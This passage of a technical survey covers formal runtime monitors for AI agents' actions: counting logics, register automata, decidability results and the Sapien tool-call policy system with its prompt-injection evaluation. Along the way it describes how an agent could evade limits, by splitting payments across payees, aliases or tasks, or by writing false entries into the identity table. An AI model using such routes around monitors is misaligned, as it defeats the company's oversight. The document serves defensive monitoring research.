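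These tools differ from monitors that count without referring to data. *Trace checking of Metric Temporal Logic with Aggregating Modalities using MapReduce* (Bianculli, Ghezzi and Krstić, 2018) presents SOLOIST, a logic that can limit the number of events in a time window or the average response time of a service. This version of SOLOIST represents events as true-or-false propositions, so a limit per payee needs a separate formula for each payee.

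### The US rule on cash transactions

US financial regulation contains a rule with almost the same form as Rule 5. Banks have to report cash transactions of more than 10,000 dollars, and a customer could try to avoid this by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones. The federal regulation *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (eCFR) therefore requires a financial institution other than a casino to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and if either the cash paid in or the cash paid out totals more than 10,000 dollars in one business day. Transactions at all of the institution's domestic branches are counted together.

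With d for the direction (in or out) and b for the business day, the total is

s ← SUM a; p, d, b O cash(i, p, d, b, a)

and the bank must file a report if s exceeds 10,000. The formula needs no time interval, because the business day is one of the data values. This also takes care of weekend deposits, which the regulation assigns to the next business day.

Unlike Rule 5, which forbids the payment and uses a sliding window, the regulation requires a report and uses business days. If Arden had withdrawn the amounts in the worked example in cash, the bank would have had nothing to report, since the daily totals were 7,000 and 8,000 dollars. A separate section, quoted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), forbids structuring transactions to evade the reports. MFOTL can't express that prohibition in full, because a log of transactions doesn't record the customer's purpose.

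Reporting thresholds vary by place and change over time, which is a good reason to store them as data. *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that some businesses near the Mexican border must report cash transactions from 1,000 dollars, under an order that runs from September 2026 to March 2027. *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* (Hill, 2026) reports that the US Treasury is moving towards looser reporting requirements for banks. If the formula looks up the threshold in a table by place and date, such changes only require new rows in the table.

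### One person with several names

A person can evade a per-payee limit by using several names. If Arden and Brook belong to the same owner, that owner received 13,000 dollars within seven hours on Monday, yet Rule 5 raised no alarm until Tuesday afternoon. With a third company, the owner could have received the same money without raising an alarm at all.

Regulators have faced this problem with cash. In *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers these rules, advises banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner, unless evidence shows otherwise. In one example, two companies have the same owner and address and continually mix their funds. The bank has concluded that they are not independent, so it must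 add one company's deposit of 6,000 dollars to the other's deposit of 5,000 dollars on the same day.

MFOTL can make this calculation if the log contains an identity table. Let owner(p, q) mean that person q is behind payee p. The total for each person is then

s ← SUM a; q O[0,24h) (pay(i, p, a) ∧ owner(p, q))

If the table lists both suppliers under one owner from the start, the monitor reports a violation at payment 3, a day earlier than before.

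The position of owner(p, q) determines which owner each payment counts towards when the company discovers the connection during the run. In the formula above, it is inside the O operator, so each payment counts towards the owner on record when the agent made it. Suppose the company initially records each supplier as its own owner, then on Tuesday at 10:00 records that one person, Clay, owns both. Only payments 5 and 6 count towards Clay. They add up to exactly 10,000 dollars, which doesn't violate the new rule, but the payments to Arden alone add up to 11,000 dollars, which violates the original rule. The company should therefore keep both rules.

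If owner(p, q) is outside the O operator, the monitor applies the current table to all payments in the window, so it finds 12,000 dollars for Clay as soon as the company records the connection. The first version matches FinCEN's guidance, under which banks are to aggregate "going forward" once they have decided that businesses are not independent. The second version is safer for a company that wants to stop fraud by its own agent.

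The table also has to name the person behind each payee directly. A company may know only that A shares an address with B, and B shares a bank account with C. Software has to follow these links to connect A with C, and a chain of links can run through any number of names. First-order temporal rules can't follow such chains in general. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) argues this for a similar problem, in which data can pass through a changing network of computers. Another program would have to work out the groups of linked names and write them to the log.

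The logic can't supply the identities. FinCEN states that no rule fits every case and leaves that decision to the bank, which has to consider staff, addresses and payments between accounts. An agent that can register new suppliers could also add false rows to the table, so the company has to prevent the agent from controlling the table.

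## The case for automata with registers

A first-order formula describes the forbidden traces, and a tool such as MonPoly works out what to store. One can also write the rule as the monitor itself, a small machine with a fixed number of states and a few memory cells called registers. A reader can then see from the rule what the machine stores and how much work it does at each event. A company can easily combine two such rules by running both machines side by side.

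The term "register automaton" refers to two different machines, as Ferrère and colleagues point out. In one kind, which suits Rule 4, a register holds a data value such as a system's name, and the machine can only test whether two values are equal. In the other kind, which suits Rule 3, a register holds an integer that the machine can increase and test. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of run-time safety for agents that use tools, also treats the two as separate lines of work. It takes its methods for unlisted data values from the first and cites the second as research on monitors with unbounded memory.

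### Registers that hold names

Finite-memory automata, which Michael Kaminski and Nissim Francez developed from an earlier model that also stored names, have registers of this kind. In Kaminski and Tan's *Regular Expressions for Languages over Infinite Alphabets* (2006), each register is either empty or holds one symbol from an unlimited supply, and no two registers hold the same symbol. The machine can copy incoming symbols into registers and compare them with stored ones, but it can't compute anything from them.

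Rule 4 allows permissions on at most three systems, so its machine has three registers, all empty at the start. If a grant concerns a system whose name is already in a register, nothing changes. If the name is new and a register is empty, the machine stores the name there. If the name is new and all three registers are full, the machine reports a breach. On grants for systems A, B, A, C, B and D, the registers hold these names after each grant:

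| Grant on | A | B | A | C | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register 1 | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Register 2 | empty | B | B | B | B | B |
| Register 3 | empty | empty | empty | C | C | C |
| Result | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | breach |

A finite automaton for the same limit needed 20,876 states for 50 systems, and it required a list of the systems in advance. The register machine works for any number of systems and needs no list. In a variant that Kaminski and Tan study, where two registers may hold the same symbol, it shrinks to one state and three transitions. The machine can take transition 1 if register 1 is empty or already holds the current name, and the other two transitions work the same way with their own registers. Several transitions may be available at once, and the machine accepts a trace if some series of choices gets through every event, which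 is impossible if the trace contains a fourth distinct name.

The machine has a fixed number of registers, so it can't store an unlimited set of names. Suppose each approval comes with a code that the agent may use only once. After the agent has used four codes, a machine with three registers has lost at least one of them, so it can't recognise every repeat.

A machine that can guess solves the opposite problem of detecting repeats. Kaminski and Tan build a two-register machine that accepts exactly those traces in which some symbol occurs at least twice. One register takes in each irrelevant symbol and immediately erases it. At some point the machine guesses that the current symbol will return, stores it in the other register and compares later symbols with it. One correct guess is enough to accept the trace. But forbidding repeats requires checking every symbol, which one guess can't do.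 Demri and Lazić state in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata* that no register automaton that guesses in this way and reads the trace once from left to right can express "no two events carry the same value".

### The freeze quantifier

Demri and Lazić study an extension of LTL that can express it. Each event has a type, such as "grant" or "use", and one data value. The freeze quantifier ↓₁ stores the current event's value in register 1, and the test ↑₁ is true at a later event if that event has the stored value. The rule on approval codes becomes

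G (use → ↓₁ X G (use → ¬↑₁))

In English, it reads "Whenever the agent uses a code, store that code. From the next event on, no use involves the stored code."

The example in their paper adds a second requirement to a rule of this form. With grants and revocations, it is

G (grant → ↓₁ X (G (grant → ¬↑₁) ∧ F (revoke ∧ ↑₁)))

No system may receive two grants, and every grant must precede a revocation on the same system. The finite trace "grant on A, grant on B, revoke on A" violates the second requirement because nobody revokes the grant on B.

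Rule 4 takes three registers:

¬F (g ∧ ↓₁ XF (g ∧ ¬↑₁ ∧ ↓₂ XF (g ∧ ¬↑₁ ∧ ¬↑₂ ∧ ↓₃ XF (g ∧ ¬↑₁ ∧ ¬↑₂ ∧ ¬↑₃))))

Without the arrows, this is the LTL formula for Rule 1. The arrows require the four grants to concern four different systems.

Demri and Lazić prove that every formula of this logic has an equivalent automaton with the same number of registers. The automaton has to be alternating, meaning it can split into copies that each read the rest of the trace and must all succeed. To check that no approval code is reused, it splits off a copy at every use. The copy stores the code in its single register and fails if the code appears again.

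Acceptance is defined as a game in which one player chooses which copy of the automaton to follow and wins if that copy fails. In the trace with grants on A and B, this player follows the copy that stored B, and no revocation comes.

The number of registers in a formula is a poor guide to how much memory a monitor needs. The formula for approval codes uses one register, but after 1,000 codes have been used, the automaton is running 1,000 copies of itself, each holding a different code. A monitor that simulates them has to store all 1,000 codes, as a first-order monitor would in a table. Unlike first-order temporal logic, the freeze quantifier doesn't support arithmetic. It can test whether two payments went to the same payee but can't add their amounts. This restriction keeps some questions about its formulas decidable.

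### Registers that hold integers

The monitors of Ferrère and colleagues read events of finitely many kinds and start with all registers at zero. Each transition specifies an event, a test on the registers, an update and the next state. If no transition applies, the monitor halts, which signals a violation. A monitor can carry out only a fixed number of instructions per event.

The simplest of these machines are counter monitors, which can add one to a register, copy it and test whether two registers are equal. For Rule 3, the monitor counts approvals in x and high-risk actions in y. It starts in the state Level:

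| State | On an approval | On a high-risk action |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Add 1 to x and go to Surplus | No transition, so the monitor halts |
| Surplus | Add 1 to x and stay | Add 1 to y. Go to Level if x and y are now equal, otherwise stay |

Suppose the agent receives two approvals and then takes three high-risk actions. The approvals raise x to 2, and the first action raises y to 1. The second raises y to 2, which equals x, so the monitor returns to Level. Level has no transition for a high-risk action, so the monitor halts at the third, the first to exceed the number of approvals.

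Ferrère and colleagues prove that a monitor with one counter that can go up and down and be tested for zero can state the same rules as a monitor with two registers that count up and can be compared with each other. The counter stores the difference between the two registers. A single register that only counts up adds nothing to a finite automaton, because there is no second register to compare it with.

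If unused approvals lapse at the end of each shift, the monitor can copy y into x and return to Level. Ferrère and colleagues prove that the monitor needs either this copy or an instruction that resets a register to zero. A counter that moves only in small steps can't get from a large surplus to zero in one event. The monitor could switch to a spare counter for the next shift, but after enough shifts with large surpluses, every counter is far from zero.

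### Why another counter adds power

One example is a payment process in which approvals may never outnumber requests and payments may never outnumber approvals. Three counters can monitor it, but two are not enough. We can see why by comparing the number of situations the monitor has to distinguish with the number of configurations it has, where a configuration is the monitor's state together with the contents of its registers.

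Two numbers describe a situation: p, the requests still waiting for approval, and q, the approvals still waiting for payment. Reaching it takes p + 2q events, because each waiting approval also had a request. Within 8,000 events, 16,008,001 situations are possible. For any two of them, some continuation is allowed after one and prohibited after the other, since p determines how many approvals may follow immediately and q determines how many payments may.

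Suppose a monitor has 1,000 states and two counters, adds at most one to each counter per event, and tests only the difference between the counters. After at most 8,000 events, that difference lies between −8,000 and 8,000, so it has 16,001 possible values. With 1,000 states, this gives 16,001,000 configurations, which is fewer than the number of situations. At least two situations therefore share a configuration, and the monitor is wrong about one of them on some continuation.

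Adding states or allowing larger steps only delays the failure, because the number of situations grows with the square of the trace's length, while the number of configurations grows in proportion to it. Ferrère and colleagues prove the general result with longer chains of this kind. A chain of k + 1 kinds of event leads to roughly nᵏ situations after n events, while a monitor with k counters has about nᵏ⁻¹ configurations. Each additional counter therefore makes it possible to state new rules.

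### Adding one register to another

The next class of machines can also add registers together, as the monitor for Rule 6 does. This lets a value double at every event, so one register can store a string of binary digits. The register starts at 1, and for each digit, the monitor doubles the register and adds the digit.

An integer register can therefore hold a name. One example in the paper is a channel on which at most k processes may broadcast, each with its own binary identifier. This is Rule 4 with a different limit. If system names arrive as binary digits, four registers are enough for Rule 4, three for the stored names and one for the incoming name. For a limit of two names, Ferrère and colleagues show that two registers with addition are not enough if the monitor must report each violation immediately. They suspect that each further register adds power in this setting too, but leave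 the question open.

If alarms may come late, six registers with addition are enough to monitor every computable safety property, meaning every safety property for which some program eventually detects each violation. The proof uses the registers to simulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Two registers store incoming events as a growing binary number. Two more hold the parts of the tape to the left and right of the current position, and the last two are used to halve numbers by repeated addition.

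This result is of little use for stopping an agent. The simulated machine can need many events to move one step along its tape, so it falls behind the trace. The monitor also computes only when an event arrives, so if an agent makes a forbidden payment and then stops, it may never raise an alarm.

Ferrère and colleagues prove that no monitor with a fixed number of registers can check that no number repeats and raise the alarm without delay, if the numbers arrive in binary. This holds even if the monitor can also subtract, multiply and compare sizes. There are 2ⁿ numbers with n digits, so 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of numbers could already have occurred. For ten digits, that is 2¹⁰²⁴ sets. While the next number arrives, the monitor has time for only about n rounds of tests, which are too few to distinguish that many sets when n is large.

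A single register could store the whole set as one enormous integer, so the obstacle is time. A monitor with addition, subtraction and comparison succeeds if the numbers arrive in unary, with seven written as seven strokes, because each number then takes much longer to arrive and the monitor can use that time to look it up in the set.

The rule that no number repeats also covers approval codes. If every payment is 6,000 dollars and all fall within 24 hours, Rule 5 forbids paying anyone twice, which is the same rule with payees' names as the numbers. The result therefore implies that no fixed number of integer registers can monitor Rule 5 without delay if the names arrive in binary.

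An ordinary program can still look up a name as its digits arrive. It stores the names in a tree that branches at each digit and follows one branch per digit, so the lookup finishes with the last digit. The tree grows with the number of payees, whereas the theorem applies to machines with a fixed number of registers. A company whose rules concern unlimited sets of names therefore cannot limit itself to a fixed number of registers.

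### Sapien, a register machine for tool calls

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents by checking each tool call against a policy written for the user's current task. Suppose the user asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. The agent can learn the right payee and amount only by reading the transactions. A list of permitted tools would have to include `send_money`, and the agent could then send any amount to anyone. A Sapien policy can require the agent to read the transactions first, and then restrict the payment to a sender and an amount that appear in the result.

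A language model writes the policy before the agent starts. Its only input is the user's request and the documentation of the tools, so instructions hidden in an email or web page can't influence the policy. The policy is a regular expression over tool calls, built from sequence, choice, repetition and an operator that lets two subtasks interleave. Sapien denies any call that doesn't match the policy. A policy can store a completed call, with its arguments and its result, in a variable that serves as a register for later tests to read.

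Sapien compiles the policy into a finite automaton and tracks every way in which the calls so far could fit it. Each possibility is a configuration, an automaton state together with the stored values. In the paper's example, the agent has to forward an invoice from the company Acme and reply to a question from Bob. Each subtask starts with a search of the inbox, whose result Sapien stores as `inv` or `bob`. The policy doesn't restrict the search terms, so either search could belong to either subtask:

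| Tool call | Active configurations afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Search for "Bob" | `inv` = search 1, or `bob` = search 1 |
| 2. Search for "Acme" | `inv` = search 1 and `bob` = search 2, or `inv` = search 2 and `bob` = search 1 |
| 3. Forward message 9 | `inv` = search 2 and `bob` = search 1 |
| 4. Reply to message 7 | `inv` = search 2 and `bob` = search 1, with both subtasks complete |

At the third call, a test checks whether message 9 is an Acme invoice in the results stored as `inv`. Only the second configuration passes, so Sapien drops the first. Sapien denies any call that no active configuration permits.

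The tests can be any Python functions. Researchers who want to analyse such expressions in advance usually restrict the tests to equality, as in Kaminski and Francez's automata. Tiffany and colleagues drop the restriction because Sapien evaluates a test only during the run, on actual values. The variables can therefore hold names, as with the first kind of register, and the tests can calculate with numbers, as with the second.

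Two further features deal with tasks that a policy can't fully describe in advance. If the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, the policy contains a gap, which the language model fills with a more specific policy once the agent has fetched the list. A test can also use a language model to answer a narrow question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. A deceived model can't permit an action that the rest of the policy forbids, because its answer is only one of the conditions.

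### Tests on AgentDojo and Toolathlon

Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with two alternatives, no policy at all and a list of permitted tools that a language model drew up for each task. They used AgentDojo, which has 97 short tasks in simulated workspace, Slack, travel and banking environments, and Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks that involve 32 applications and over 600 tools. The models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.

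To evaluate security, the researchers assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and that every question to a language model during the run received the answer the attacker wanted. They then asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. They did not measure how often an attack fooled the agent. Software first checked whether the policy ruled out a tool that the attack needed. It then replayed known attacks where these existed and had another agent search for new ones. The researchers decided the remaining cases by hand.

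| Tasks | Attacks | Models | Blocked by the tool list | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all 97 | 949 | all four | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all 108 | 212 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 chosen at random | 40 per model | all four | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The gap is much larger on Toolathlon because the attacks there use tools that the task needs, so a list of tools can't exclude them. An agent that does harm through permitted actions presents the same difficulty. However, the researchers wrote the Toolathlon attack goals themselves. The comparison also doesn't show how much the stored values contributed, because Sapien's policies also restrict the order of calls and their arguments.

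Of the attacks that remained possible, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of a text, such as a false statement in a file that the agent was supposed to write. In another 16% on Toolathlon, the language could have expressed a tighter policy than the model wrote, such as one that named the exact file instead of its folder.

Agents completed nearly as many tasks with the policies as without them. On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without a policy. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. Some failures came from wrong guesses about data, as when a policy required "London Luxury Hotel" but the database contained "London Luxury".

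Running the automaton took under a millisecond per step in the ordinary tests. Writing the policy took an average of 148 seconds per task on the full Toolathlon set, where the average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy.

### Whether Sapien can limit a total

A Sapien policy limits the number of calls unless they are inside a repetition. In the paper's to-do list example, the finished policy allows one forwarded email and one sent email, and denies a third email. For Rule 1, a policy can include three optional grants and let the agent's other calls interleave with them.

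Limiting a sum appears possible too. When a variable is inside a repetition, Sapien collects the calls in a list, which a Python test can add up. A limit of 10,000 dollars on all payments in a task might look like this:

```
(pay(amount=PREDICATE(within_limit))@paid)*

def within_limit(amount):
    return sum(p.args["amount"] for p in paid) + amount <= 10000
```

Tiffany and colleagues give no example of a running total. In their list example, the test comes after the repetition has ended, but the test for a running total reads a list that is still growing and doesn't exist before the first payment. An implementation would have to treat the missing list as empty.

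Rule 5 is harder because it needs a separate total for each payee. In Sapien's grammar, a test receives the proposed value of only one argument, so a test on the amount doesn't have access to the payee. For a supplier known in advance, the policy can name the payee and add up only that supplier's payments. For other payees, the test could treat every payment as going to whoever has received the most so far, but that would block many legitimate payments.

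The more serious limitation is that each policy governs a single task. An agent that pays the same supplier 9,000 dollars in each of three tasks on one day stays within a 10,000-dollar limit each time. The agent that collected three permissions between Monday and Wednesday would also have had a new policy for each task, each permitting the grant that task needed. A Python test could look up earlier totals in a database that outlasts the task. But the model that writes the policy receives only the user's request and the tool documentation, so someone would have to add the company's limit to that input.

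## Checking a rule before the agent runs

Sapien's language model writes a new policy for every task, and nobody is likely to compare each one by hand with the company's other rules. Software could make the comparison, but how reliably depends on the language the rules are written in. For rules in LTL, there are algorithms that can settle the comparison before the agent starts, but no such algorithm can exist for several of the languages that can express Rules 3, 5 and 6.

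### Contradictions, redundant rules and proofs about a system

The six rules can't contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing obeys all of them. Contradictions appear when a company also tells the agent what it must do. Suppose an emergency procedure requires the agent to shut down a server at the event right after an intrusion, and a shutdown counts as a high-risk action. The procedure doesn't conflict with Rule 3 on traces without an intrusion, so a plain satisfiability check finds no problem. To find the conflict, the company has to add to the check the situation it is worried about, for example with the formula ¬approve U intrusion, which means that an intrusion comes before the first approval. No trace obeys this formula, the procedure and Rule 3 together.

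A rule is redundant if the other rules imply it. Rule 1 makes Rule 2 redundant, since an agent that obtains at most three permissions in the whole run can't hold four at once. Software can detect this by checking whether any trace obeys Rule 1 and breaks Rule 2. A company that didn't know this might raise the limit in Rule 2 to five, which would have no effect.

Model checking, which can prove that a system never breaks a rule, also becomes a satisfiability question if a formula can describe the system. Conversely, model checking can test whether a set of rules is satisfiable, by checking whether a system that can produce every trace produces one that obeys them. Laroussinie and colleagues use this connection for Counting LTL. With 20 propositions, an event can take more than a million forms, so their system stays small by spelling out each event one proposition at a time.

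### What counting adds to the cost

Computer scientists classify such problems by how much memory an algorithm needs in the worst case. For a problem in PSPACE, the memory grows at most as a fixed power of the length of the rules, such as its square. For a problem in EXPSPACE, it may grow exponentially. "Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the correct answer in every case.

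Decker, Habermehl and colleagues (2017), in *Model-checking Counting Temporal Logics on Flat Structures*, compare several counting logics, including a frequency LTL in which φ has to hold at only a given share of the events before ψ. The table combines their results with those for Counting LTL and for counts in time windows:

| Rule language | Satisfiability and model checking | Source |
|---|---|---|
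| LTL | PSPACE-complete | Laroussinie and colleagues, Decker and colleagues |
| Counting LTL, each condition only "at least" or only "at most" | PSPACE-complete | Laroussinie and colleagues |
| Counting LTL, any condition on positive sums | EXPSPACE-complete | Laroussinie and colleagues |
| Counting LTL with subtraction | undecidable | Laroussinie and colleagues |
| Frequency LTL | undecidable | Decker and colleagues |
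| Metric temporal logic with counts, on finite traces | satisfiability decidable, but not primitive recursive | Madnani and colleagues |

"Not primitive recursive" means the worst-case running time outgrows every fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2 to the power 2 to the power 2ⁿ. An algorithm exists, but nobody can give a useful bound on how long it will take.

Exact counts raise the complexity from PSPACE to EXPSPACE. A number with 30 binary digits can exceed a billion, so a short formula can refer to the event exactly a billion places later. This lets it describe a computer with a billion memory cells. The trace lists the contents of all the cells, then lists them again after one step of computation, and the formula compares each cell with the same cell in the next list. Checking whether such a formula is satisfiable is as hard as predicting what that computer will do.

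"At most" and "at least" don't allow this. Suppose each request must receive an answer before ten further grants, and three waiting requests have seven, four and nine grants left. An algorithm has to store only the four, because an answer in time for that request is in time for the others. If each answer had to come after exactly ten grants, the algorithm would have to store all three numbers.

Rule 1 and the 10-point risk budget are both of the "at least" kind, since they forbid reaching a certain total. The pair of limits on reads and exports is also of this kind once we split its "or" into two formulas. The fixed limits a company is likely to write are therefore no harder to check in the worst case than LTL formulas, even though they are written as short binary numbers.

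Checking a rule also takes a lot of computation when the rule refers to exact times. The last row of the table covers intervals that consist of a single moment, such as "exactly one hour later". Madnani and colleagues show that a fixed tower of exponentials bounds the computation for rules without such intervals, such as "at most three grants in any hour".

### A set of rules that runs a program

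Subtraction makes the problem undecidable because a set of rules can then force the trace to follow the steps of a computer program. The program runs on a two-counter machine, which has two whole numbers, C and D, and a numbered list of instructions. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one from a counter unless it is zero, or halt. Marvin Minsky showed in 1967 that such machines can carry out any computation. One counter can store several numbers, for example as the exponents in 2ᵃ · 3ᵇ · 5ᶜ, while the other helps multiply and divide. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts, so none can do so for every two-counter machine.

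Here is a small machine that moves the number 2 from C to D:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | Add 1 to C and go to 2 |
| 2 | Add 1 to C and go to 3 |
| 3 | If C is 0, go to 5. Otherwise subtract 1 from C and go to 4 |
| 4 | Add 1 to D and go to 3 |
| 5 | Halt |

To turn it into rules, we use one event for each step. The propositions at₁ to at₅ give the number of the instruction. The events incC and decC add one to C and subtract one from it, and zeroC records that the machine found C to be zero. The events incD, decD and zeroD do the same for D. The machine's run becomes this trace:

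| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Type | incC | incC | decC | incD | decC | incD | zeroC | halt |
| incC minus decC so far | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| incD minus decD so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The set of rules has four parts:

1. The trace follows the list of instructions. Plain LTL can state this. The trace starts with at₁, and the formula for instruction 3 is G (at₃ → ((zeroC ∧ X at₅) ∨ (decC ∧ X at₄))). The other instructions have similar formulas, and each event has exactly one instruction number and one type. Counting LTL uses infinite traces, so instruction 5 repeats forever.
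2. Neither counter falls below zero. For C, the formula is ¬F[#decC − #incC ≥ 1] true. This is Rule 3, with incC as the approvals and decC as the high-risk actions.
3. The machine finds a counter to be zero only when it is. For C, the formula is ¬F[#incC − #decC ≥ 1] zeroC. Together with part 2, it means that increments minus decrements equal zero at every zeroC event.
4. The machine halts. The formula is F halt.

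Part 1 allows more than one next event only at instruction 3, where the value of C rules out either zeroC or decC. At event 3, C is 2, so zeroC would break part 3. At event 7, C is 0, so decC would break part 2. The same reasoning applies to any two-counter machine, so the machine's true run is the only trace that obeys parts 1 to 3. This trace obeys part 4 if and only if the machine halts, so the rules are satisfiable exactly when it halts. An algorithm that decided satisfiability would therefore also decide whether any two-counter machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

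Laroussinie and colleagues write out the undecidability proof for model checking. They represent a counter machine's instructions as a finite system, which can also produce traces with wrong zero tests. Their formula requires every trace to halt or contain an arithmetic error. The only trace without an error is the machine's true run, so the system satisfies the formula exactly when the machine halts.

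Besides Rule 3, this proof needs only rules that test whether a balance is zero. A company could easily write such a rule, for example "the agent may close the books only when it has used every approval". The proof also works for averages, because a sum is zero exactly when the average is. An automaton with two integer registers that it can raise, lower and test for zero is a two-counter machine, so no algorithm can determine in general whether it accepts at least one trace.

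### Rules that compare names

A language that only tests whether two names are equal has no arithmetic, yet it can also become undecidable. Lazić (2008), in *Safety Alternating Automata on Data Words*, examined the freeze quantifier for safety rules alone. The other results in this table come from Demri and Lazić, who also report the findings on first-order logic:

| Question | Finite traces | Infinite traces |
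|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability of freeze LTL with one register | decidable, not primitive recursive | undecidable, but a program can confirm every contradiction |
| The same for safety rules only | decidable | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Satisfiability of freeze LTL with two registers, or with one register and past operators | undecidable, but a search finds an allowed trace if there is one | undecidable, with no such partial method |
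| Does a register automaton accept any trace? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Does register automaton B accept every trace that A accepts? | decidable if B has one register, undecidable in general | undecidable, even if B has one register |
| Satisfiability of first-order logic with variables for events | decidable with two variables, undecidable with three | decidable with two variables, undecidable with three |

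The undecidable entries differ in which answers a program can still confirm. On finite traces, it can try all traces of length one, then all of length two, and so on. Only the pattern of equal and different names matters, so each length has finitely many cases. The search finds an allowed trace if one exists, but never ends if the rules contradict each other. With one register on infinite traces, a program can confirm any contradiction but may run forever when the rules are compatible.

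The gap between one register and two again comes from counter machines. A grant on a new system stands for adding one to a counter, and revoking that grant stands for subtracting one. The counter's value is then the number of systems with an unrevoked grant. A zero test requires every earlier grant to have been revoked before the test. One register is enough to enforce this, by storing the system's name at each grant and looking ahead for the revocation.

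However, a formula that has one register and only looks ahead can't detect a revocation on a system that never had a grant. The revocation represents an instruction to subtract one from the machine's counter, but the number of open grants stays the same, so the counter is too high. Demri and Lazić prove that one-register formulas correspond to machines whose counters may increase by mistake at any time. For finite runs, an algorithm can determine whether such a faulty machine reaches its goal. Adding a past operator lets the formula look back from each revocation to its grant, which rules out these mistakes, but then no algorithm can determine whether the machine reaches its goal. Adding a second register has the same effect through a different encoding.

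Register automata are easier to analyse because the actual names don't matter. An algorithm only has to track the automaton's state, along with which registers are empty and which hold the same name. Three registers allow 15 such patterns, however many systems exist. In the machine for Rule 4, the registers fill in order and always hold different names, so only four patterns occur. On its own, the rule is therefore about as easy to analyse as a count from zero to three.

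Finding a redundant rule is harder than finding a contradiction, because it requires checking whether automaton B accepts every trace that automaton A accepts. This is undecidable in general for automata that guess. If B is deterministic, so that it never has a choice of transitions, we can swap its accepting and rejecting verdicts, run it alongside A and check whether any trace passes both. The machine for Rule 4 that stores each new name in the next empty register is deterministic, so software can check whether other register rules make Rule 4 redundant. The freeze formula for the same rule uses three registers and belongs to an undecidable language, but a language can be undecidable without every rule in it being hard to check.

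First-order temporal logic can express everything the freeze quantifier can. If name(x) means that the current event carries the name x, we can replace ↓₁ φ with ∃x (name(x) ∧ φ) and the test ↑₁ with name(x). MonPoly's language also has past operators, so no algorithm can find every contradiction between its rules. Adding sums and counts can't change that, and gives a second way to build the two-counter machine.

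### Restrictions and their price

One way to restore decidability is to count only upwards and compare each count with a fixed number. This excludes Rule 3, because even two counts that only rise lead to undecidability if a rule can compare them with each other. Rule 2 can still be checked. The formula ¬F F[#g − #r ≥ 4] true uses subtraction, but Rule 2 also has an LTL formula, which existing algorithms can analyse. A company can make Rule 3 expressible in LTL too by letting all but 20 unused approvals lapse, but this changes the policy and requires a longer formula.

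Another option is to keep Rule 3 but ask a more limited question about it. Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet (2012), in *Counting CTL*, study logics that can refer to the different ways a run may continue. One of their examples has the form of Rule 3: a system must never receive more messages than it has sent. They prove that software can check a single limit on the difference between two such counts in polynomial time on a finite system.

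Shortest-path methods can check a rule that high-risk actions must never outnumber approvals. We give each approval a weight of +1, each high-risk action −1 and every other event 0. The rule fails if some path from the start has a negative total. Suppose a workflow obtains two approvals, makes a high-risk change and tests the result, repeating the change if the test fails. Each retry adds −1 to the total, so enough retries use up any surplus of approvals. In this workflow, the third change breaks the rule. An algorithm needs to find only one path or loop with a negative total to show that the rule can fail.

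If the workflow has two balances, software can check each in turn, because one negative total is enough for a breach. The question in the proof about two-counter machines can't be split this way, because the same run has to pass every test on both counters. Laroussinie and colleagues show that model checking becomes undecidable once a condition can combine several differences with "and" and "or".

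Moving the counters from the rules into the description of the system generally doesn't help. Decker and Pirogov (2019), in *Flat Model Checking for Counting LTL Using Quantifier-Free Presburger Arithmetic*, point out that systems with counters can contain a two-counter machine. This makes even the LTL question of whether such a system ever reaches a given state undecidable. So a developer who writes the rules in plain LTL and does the counting in ordinary code can't expect an algorithm to analyse the two together, unless the counters have fixed limits.

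A different restriction limits the shape of the system. A system is flat if each state lies on at most one simple loop (a loop that visits no state twice). Once a run leaves a loop in a flat system, it can't return to it, so the run is fully described by its route and the number of times it goes around each loop.

For example, suppose a workflow runs a loop that collects one approval per round. After that loop ends, the workflow collects three more approvals, then runs a second loop in which each round has one approval followed by two high-risk actions. After *a* rounds of the first loop and *b* of the second, the balance is *a* + 3 − *b*. Rule 3 fails if *b* can exceed *a* + 3, as it does with no rounds of the first loop and four of the second. With ten balances, there would be ten such expressions in the same two variables. These expressions belong to Presburger arithmetic, a decidable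 theory in which whole numbers can be added and compared but not multiplied with each other.

Decker and colleagues show how much flatness changes. The table gives the complexity of model checking:

| Rule language | Any finite system | Flat finite system |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Frequency LTL | undecidable | at most nondeterministic exponential time |
| LTL with counts and subtraction | undecidable | decidable |

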